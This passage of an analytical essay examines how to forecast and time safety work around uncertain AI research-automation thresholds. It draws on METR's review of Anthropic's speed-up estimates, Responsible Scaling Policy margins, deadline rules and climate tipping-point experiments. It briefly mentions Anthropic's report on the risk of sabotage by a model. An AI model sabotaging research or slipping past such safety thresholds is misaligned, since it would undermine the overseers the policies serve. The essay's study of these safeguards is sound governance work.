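This is because one observation fixes the level of the speed-up but not its growth rate. Most simulations that reached 1.7x in November had climbed steeply from a low level in May. Suppose a typical one had a speed-up of 1.1x in May. Its gain above 1 rose from 0.1 to 0.7, or sevenfold in six months, doubling about every 2.1 months. In a simulation that rose from 1.2x to 1.7x, the gain grew only 3.5-fold, doubling every 3.3 months. If the gain has to grow another tenfold, the first simulation takes 7 months and the second takes 11.

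The result is sensitive to the May figure. If the speed-up in May had been 1.3x, the gain would have doubled every 4.9 months, and a tenfold rise would take 16 months. Changing the May estimate by 0.1, which is less than anyone can measure reliably, moves the date by five months in this example.

### When filtering is a sound way to update

Filtering the simulations applies Bayes' rule. If the model is right and the observation is exact, the forecaster's beliefs should now match the distribution of the surviving simulations, however few there are. With 10,000 simulations, a 4% chance would leave up to 400 that reach 1.7x, enough to estimate a median.

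But an observation to which a model gave less than 4% is also evidence against the model. Suppose that in August a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given a 30% chance of such a speed-up. The probability that the model is badly wrong is now

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%.

Filtering doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, because every surviving simulation uses the same equations. A better model could give a date before or after February 2027. An event with a 4% chance under the model doesn't always discredit it, but it does when someone can describe a plausible alternative under which the event was much more likely.

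In the median case, the surviving simulations reach 1.7x with AI that has the research taste of a median researcher. METR's November tests suggest that public models have worse taste than that, since they did poorly on open-ended tasks. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. If they are not, the real speed-up probably came from faster coding and many more experiments, and the surviving simulations overstate AI's research taste. AI would then have further to go before it could replace the best researchers, and February 2027 would be too early.

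METR's figure is also uncertain, so a forecaster who keeps only simulations that match 1.7x is treating a rough estimate as exact. They could instead keep every simulation and give more weight to those that make METR's estimate more likely. Suppose that in August, the forecaster's median estimate of November's speed-up was 1.3x, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7x, and that METR's figure is typically wrong by a factor of 1.25 in either direction. If the forecast and METR's error are both lognormal, the forecaster's best estimate of the true speed-up is then only about 1.4x.

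That calculation relies on the August distribution, which a forecaster has reason to trust less after being surprised. There was other evidence against that distribution. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. With a wider August distribution, the best estimate would be closer to METR's.

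Filtering works best when the surprise comes from an unusual value of an input that the model already includes, the observation is accurate, and the surviving simulations also agree with other evidence. It is not clear that any of these conditions holds here. Lifland and colleagues changed both the model's inputs and its structure to find the source of its error, but could not reach strong conclusions. The filtered date is best read as an estimate of when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive if their August model were right and the speed-up really were 1.7x. The group did not simply adopt February 2027 as its own forecast.

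### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much more. Cotra worked at METR by then, but she took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

She first assumes that progress means growth in effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let s be the share of progress that algorithms normally supply, and a the overall speed-up. Algorithms must then improve

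m = 1 + (a − 1)/s

times as fast as before. For a doubling of overall progress, m is 2.5 if algorithms normally supply two-thirds of it and 3 if they supply half. These values match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widened it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Her next assumption is that better algorithms come from labor and experiments in roughly equal measure, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to

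(labor)^0.5 × (compute for experiments)^0.5.

If compute for experiments stays on its old path, labor has to increase by a factor of m². If m is between 2 and 3, researchers therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

Finally, Cotra assumes that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for this. At the faster pace, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, but the company can't speed up hiring to match, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10, although she calls this very uncertain.

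The equation in Kwa's model gives a rough estimate of how much this last step can add. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, but have improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. They would now be 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been at the normal pace. If β, which sets how quickly improvements become harder to find, is 0.3, the required uplift rises from 6.25 to about 10. If β is 1, it rises to more than 30. Kwa considered that whole range plausible.

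Other assumptions lower the figure. If AI accounts for only a 1.7x speed-up, the first two steps give an uplift of about 4 to 6. If Anthropic also increased its compute for experiments in proportion to its researchers' speed, as Tadepalli suggests, labor needs to rise only by a factor of m, not m², and doubling progress would require an uplift of 2.5 to 3 before allowing for harder discoveries.

Cotra noticed that her figure of 10 was close to what Anthropic's own staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, because staff voted with emoji and people in controlled trials have overestimated their own speed. The match therefore supports Cotra's figure only weakly.

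Cotra defines an uplift of 10 as ten times the speed, which is worth more than ten times the staff. She compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

If Cotra is right, forecasters were badly wrong about today's uplift as well as about the future. Her figure of 10 covers research labor as a whole, but AI probably helps most with coding, which suggests a coding uplift of at least 10. The gain above 1 would then be at least three doublings above Kokotajlo's August estimate and at most about one doubling below his threshold of 20 for an Automated Coder. At his pace of one doubling every five months, coding uplift would reach 20 in little more than five months, and it may have passed 20 already. Either an Automated Coder is very close, or the threshold of 20 was too low.

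### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which the company sets out how it will manage risks from more capable models, contains a threshold of a different kind. Its position is known because Anthropic chose it. As Cotra describes the version in effect since July 2026, two conditions define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI":

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
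- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

Her case is stronger for the second condition than for the first, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. On the first condition, METR's best estimate is about 2, but its plausible range begins at 1.3. METR also compared the new pace with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. But the words "or expects" mean that Anthropic does not have to wait for a measured doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,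 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, as the financial news site Benzinga (2026) reported. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been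 more informative than "less than two".

METR also examined whether Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by exactly how much, and he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

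Even when a threshold's position is known, it can therefore be hard to tell when AI crosses it, because a crossing may go undetected for months. The difference between an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2 is smaller than the error in any available measurement. The people with the best data were also those the threshold was meant to bind, and outsiders learned of the August estimate only in November.

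## Timing safety work when the threshold may be near or far

A company that wants protections in place before AI crosses a threshold has to choose a date for finishing them. If it chooses the median date of a forecast, there is an even chance that AI will cross the threshold first. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm of finishing late compares with the drawbacks of finishing early.

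### A rule for the deadline

Let e be the cost of each month that a safeguard is ready before AI crosses the threshold, such as salaries and slower product releases. Let l be the cost of each month that AI is past the threshold without the safeguard, and F(t) the chance of a crossing by month t. Postponing the deadline by a month saves e if the crossing is still to come, which has probability 1 − F(t), and costs l if the crossing has already happened, which has probability F(t). Postponing pays until the two balance:

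e(1 − F(t)) = lF(t).

The safeguard should therefore be ready on the date when

F(t) = e/(e + l).

The median forecast date for the crossing is the right deadline for safety work only if finishing a month too late is as bad as finishing a month too early. If lateness is nine times as bad, the right deadline is the date by which the chance of a crossing reaches 10%. Economists call this the newsvendor rule, because a newspaper seller can use the same reasoning to decide how many copies to order.

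Two normally distributed forecasts can have the same median, 48 months from now, but standard deviations of 10 and 30 months.

| | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline if lateness costs the same as earliness | 48 | 48 |
| Deadline if lateness costs 3 times as much | 41 | 28 |
| Deadline if lateness costs 9 times as much | 35 | 10 |
| Deadline if lateness costs 19 times as much | 32 | already past |
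| Chance that the crossing is more than 72 months away | 0.8% | 21% |

*Deadlines are in months from now.*

Both forecasts could be summarized as "four years away", but at a cost ratio of nine their deadlines are more than two years apart. Part of that gap comes from using a normal distribution, which in the wide forecast gives a 5.5% chance that AI has already crossed the threshold. If a forecaster can rule that out, the 10% date moves from 10 months to 17 months.

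People who disagree about the median date may still agree on a deadline for safety work if they base it on the date by which they see a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. In August, the AI Futures Project's three authors had medians more than two years apart, but their 10% dates were close together.

### Lead times and slow research

A safeguard has to work by the deadline, so its development has to start earlier by however long it takes. If development takes 12 months and being late is nine times as bad as being early, under the narrow forecast it can wait until 23 months from now. Under the wide forecast, it should have started two months ago, or should start five months from now if it is certain that AI has not yet crossed the threshold.

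Lead times are uncertain too, and safety projects can overrun. The start date should then be the 10th percentile of the difference between the crossing date and the lead time. If the lead time has a standard deviation of 6 months, the start date under the narrow forecast moves from 23 months away to 21. Under the wide forecast it moves by less than a month, because the crossing date is much more uncertain than the lead time.

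When the start date for a safeguard has passed, a cruder but quicker one becomes more attractive. A company might restrict who can use a model, which it can do in weeks, while it builds security measures that take a year to finish.

The late tail of a wide forecast strengthens the case for slow research. A research program that needs six years has a 21% chance of finishing before the crossing under the wide forecast, but less than a 1% chance under the narrow one. A funder who believed the narrow forecast should therefore probably spend the money elsewhere. If the research is useful only when it finishes in time, the wide forecast makes it about 26 times as valuable. Someone who is very unsure about the threshold has reason to fund both quick protections and slow research, and less reason to fund work timed to finish around the median.

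### Safety margins in scaling policies

Because they might cross a threshold unexpectedly, AI companies test models at set intervals and act some distance before the estimated threshold. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by AI governance researchers. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that its higher safety levels described systems nobody had built. Anthropic compared the policy to building an airplane while flying it.

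| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | How it allows for error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests every 3 months | A sixfold buffer in effective compute |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better fine-tuning and prompting | Counts a threshold as passed unless tests show the model is well below it |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, plus an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Publishes an argument about the level of risk, which outsiders review in some cases |

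The sixfold buffer did not work as planned. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict such distances, so it relied on rough predictions. One round of tests also finished three days late, and the company lengthened the interval between rounds to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

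Suppose a company tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and keeps a sixfold buffer below the threshold. A model just outside the buffer at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold at the next. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the fourfold rise takes about six and a half months, and crossing the whole buffer takes a little over eight.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said that if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule does not require an estimate of the distance to the threshold. The policy also used an easier milestone as an early signal, namely the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. By the time models reached that milestone, Anthropic aimed to have, or be close to having, the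 stronger security it would need at the threshold for automating research.

This approach becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

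### Does the margin cover the right uncertainty?

A margin can allow for error in measuring today's AI, for progress between tests, or for uncertainty about where the threshold is. Uncertainty about the threshold usually requires a far larger margin than the other two.

Suppose a company measures time horizons with a standard error of 0.9 doublings, as in the estimate for Opus 4.6, and accepts a 5% chance of acting too late. If it knows where the threshold is, it can act 1.5 doublings below it. Now suppose it has only a threshold prior with a standard deviation of 4 doublings. Acting 1.5 doublings below the mean of that prior leaves a 36% chance that AI has already crossed. The margin that brings the chance down to 5% is

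1.645 × √(0.9² + 4²) ≈ 6.7 doublings,

or about 2.4 years of progress at 131 days per doubling.

The sixfold buffer has the same limitation. In the AI Futures Model, the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs changes by a factor of about 23 depending on a single assumption, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

Anthropic's margins make more sense when the company defines a threshold as an ability it can test directly. If the threshold is helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon, testers can look for that ability without knowing how much compute produces it. The margin then only has to cover flaws in the tests and progress between them. But a company that chooses which ability triggers its safeguards can still be wrong about the level at which the danger begins. Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold requires a doubling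 of the pace of progress, and nobody knows whether AI research becomes hard to control at 1.5 times the old pace, twice or ten times.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether AI has passed a threshold. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger lighter safeguards. Using several thresholds suits a wide prior better than using a single margin, because the lighter safeguards can start near the prior's 5% or 10% point and the more demanding ones later.

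### Thresholds found only by crossing them

Climate economists have studied how to act when nobody knows where a dangerous threshold is. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown temperature threshold to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. Crossing the threshold permanently changes the climate, for instance by making temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide. The policymaker in the model has to reach a temperature to learn whether it is safe.

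Every temperature between the highest one so far and an upper limit M is equally likely to be the threshold. The chance that warming from T to T′ crosses it is therefore

(T′ − T)/(M − T).

In the main version, M is 4.27°C and the expected threshold as of 2005 was 2.5°C. If the threshold has not yet been crossed, a further tenth of a degree has a 3% chance of crossing it at 0.73°C of warming, 6% at 2.5°C and 13% at 3.5°C. Each increase that doesn't cross the threshold raises the chance that the next one will, as with the uniform prior for AI thresholds.

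The possibility of a climate threshold raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide to as much as $14, and lowered peak warming from 3.3°C to as little as 2.8°C. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the published version of the study, reports that the effect on the tax grows over time. Aversion to unknown probabilities mattered much less, raising the 2015 tax by only 6% even when it was extreme.

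Lemoine and Traeger also found that a more spread-out prior weakened the case for acting now. With the limit M at 3°C, the 2015 tax rose as high as $16.50. As they raised M towards 9°C, the tax fell back towards its level with no threshold. This seems to contradict the deadline rule, under which a wider forecast calls for earlier action. The tax fell partly because raising M also moved the expected threshold further away, from 1.9°C to 4.9°C.

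The best date also depends on the kind of loss. Under the deadline rule, every month of lateness adds to the loss. If the harm is instead a single loss X at the moment of an unprepared crossing, the safeguard should be ready when the chance of crossing in the next month, given no crossing so far, reaches e/X, where e is the loss from each month of being early. If X is 100e, the best date is 31 months away under the narrow forecast and 19 months away under the wide one. If X is only 20e, the dates are 43 and 77 months away. A wider forecast spreads the chance of crossing over more months, which makes the best date earlier when the loss is very large and later when it is moderate.

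Whether a policymaker can stop in time also matters. When Lemoine and Traeger removed the delay between emissions and warming from their model, the best policy held the temperature for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe. With the delay, holding it there was no longer efficient. An AI company that hopes to stop at the last safe level has a similar difficulty if its next model is already in training or its competitors carry on.

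Tankov (2025) adds uncertainty about whether the threshold has already been crossed. In his model, the best climate policy alternates between strong and weak as the perceived risk rises and falls. If AI policy followed the same logic, readings close to a threshold could lead companies to tighten and relax their safeguards repeatedly. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, stress that records matter because decision-makers who can observe all past actions can reconstruct the risk those actions created and follow the best path. Outsiders who see only redacted reports on AI research cannot do this.

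### Groups that face an uncertain threshold

The discussion so far has assumed that a single planner chooses the date. When several companies or countries have to hold back together, uncertainty about where the threshold lies can change whether they cooperate at all.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy 10 chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first announced a target and a personal pledge, both nonbinding, and then chose how many chips to contribute.

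| What the group knew | Average total contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | None avoided it |
| Both uncertain | 80 | None avoided it |

Uncertainty about the threshold halved students' contributions, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce them. Threshold uncertainty also made pledges unreliable. When the threshold and loss were known, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 18% when the threshold was uncertain.

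In a second experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the width at which cooperation fails. Suppose nine players have given their share of the amount that guarantees safety. The tenth can withhold one expensive chip and save €0.95, which is its price less the €0.05 it would have returned. This raises the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width of the range, so withholding pays if the range is wider than

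15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

They tested five ranges, all centered on 150 chips, with 500 students. With a known threshold, 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups were certain to avoid it and the other six had at least a 30% chance. When the range was twice as wide, from 140 to 160, cooperation collapsed and no group avoided the loss. Results were about as bad for the two wider ranges.

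Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested whether a warning halfway through a game could help a group reach a threshold. Their 750 participants played in groups of five over ten rounds and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group's contributions fell short. Some groups were first told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned after five rounds that it was around 150, which meant danger was closer than they had thought. Among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was 150, 64% reached it. Only 36% did so after a precise late warning and 28% after a vaguer one, the same share as among groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 throughout. The warnings raised contributions, but too late to make up for the first five rounds.

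These games were played for small sums, and they leave out the competition for profits between AI companies, which probably makes restraint harder. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that an uncertain threshold is still better than none, because it reviews earlier experiments in which players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than without a threshold.

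Anthropic's policy has moved in the direction the games would predict. The company used to commit to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now says that if one developer paused, the least careful companies could set the pace, and it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it will not keep.

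Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of waiting for better science. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

### When better measurement is worth more than earlier action

For a single planner with a normal forecast, the expected cost of following the deadline rule is

(e + l) × σ × φ(z),

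where σ is the standard deviation of the crossing date, φ is the normal density and z is the number of standard deviations between the deadline and the median. If lateness costs nine times as much as earliness, this comes to about 1.75σ months of being early. The wide forecast therefore costs three times as much as the narrow one, even when the planner chooses the best deadline for each. Every month that research takes off the standard deviation is worth 1.75 months of keeping the safeguard ready, provided the result arrives in time to use.

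The gain in readiness depends on what the research measures. In the earlier example with a threshold 10 doublings away, measuring today's time horizon perfectly would add about three weeks of readiness, while halving the standard deviation of the threshold prior would add about a year. Part of that reduction is achievable with existing AI. For example, settling how real projects convert into test tasks would cut the standard deviation of Lifland's *AI 2027* threshold by about a third.

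A company should wait for measurements only if it doesn't yet need to start work on the safeguard. Under the narrow forecast, with a 12-month lead time, it could spend a year and a half on research first. Under the wide forecast, it should start the safeguard now and measure at the same time, because if it waited and the threshold turned out to be close, it would not have enough time to finish. If the threshold turns out to be distant, it should then slow down.

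When the obstacle is getting people to cooperate, modest improvements in measurement may not help. In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds by 70% had no effect, while one that narrowed it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss. Forecasts of AI thresholds are far less precise than that.

### The case against acting on a wide range

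A wide enough prior always gives some chance of a crossing soon, and if the potential loss is large enough, even a small chance can seem like sufficient reason to act now. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, and that the harms of acting too early are easy to overlook. Regulation can favor established companies over startups and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research that people never attempted.

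The deadline rule partly answers this objection, because it requires an estimate of the harm from being early. A security team that costs little and is useful anyway should be ready very early. A halt to AI development costs far more per month, so under the same forecast it is justified only once the probability of crossing is much higher. But the objection holds when the ratio of harms is extreme. If someone claims that being late is 1,000 times as bad as being early, the deadline is the date when the chance of crossing reaches 0.1%. No forecaster knows that part of the distribution, so the deadline depends almost entirely on the shape they happened to choose.

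False alarms are another drawback of being early. A safeguard finished at the 10% date will be ready before the crossing nine times out of ten. The average wait is 13 months under the narrow forecast and 40 under the wide one, which is long enough for people to conclude that the warning was wrong and ignore the next. A planner can include lost trust in e, the penalty for being early. If this doubles e, the deadline moves less than four months later under the narrow forecast and 11 months later under the wide one. Forecasters can limit the loss of trust by publishing the probability with the warning, since a 10% chance that does not come true is not a failed forecast.

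Some harms have no threshold. If AI displaces workers or spreads false information a little more each year, policymakers can watch the harm grow and respond in proportion, so a threshold forecast adds little. But a gradual harm can still grow faster than policymakers respond. If it doubles every five months and the response takes a year to begin, the harm will be more than five times as large by then.

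Sarma and colleagues answer these objections by timing each response to suit its domain. They would tie safety and security measures to AI's demonstrated capabilities before companies release it, and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, but the programs that would deliver it take years to create, so governments have to build them in advance.

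This advice is sensible, but it gives no way to decide how early is too early, so the cost ratio is still needed. Sarma and colleagues also write that the difference between AGI arriving in 2027 and in 2030 is of "limited operational consequence". That is true for a government deciding whether to build expertise, but not for anyone working on a safeguard that takes two years to develop.

They are wary of automatic tripwires because AI has passed professional exams and other supposed milestones without any dramatic change in policy. They prefer triggers that make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. By early 2026, AI had come close to the first trigger on software projects that are easy to check.
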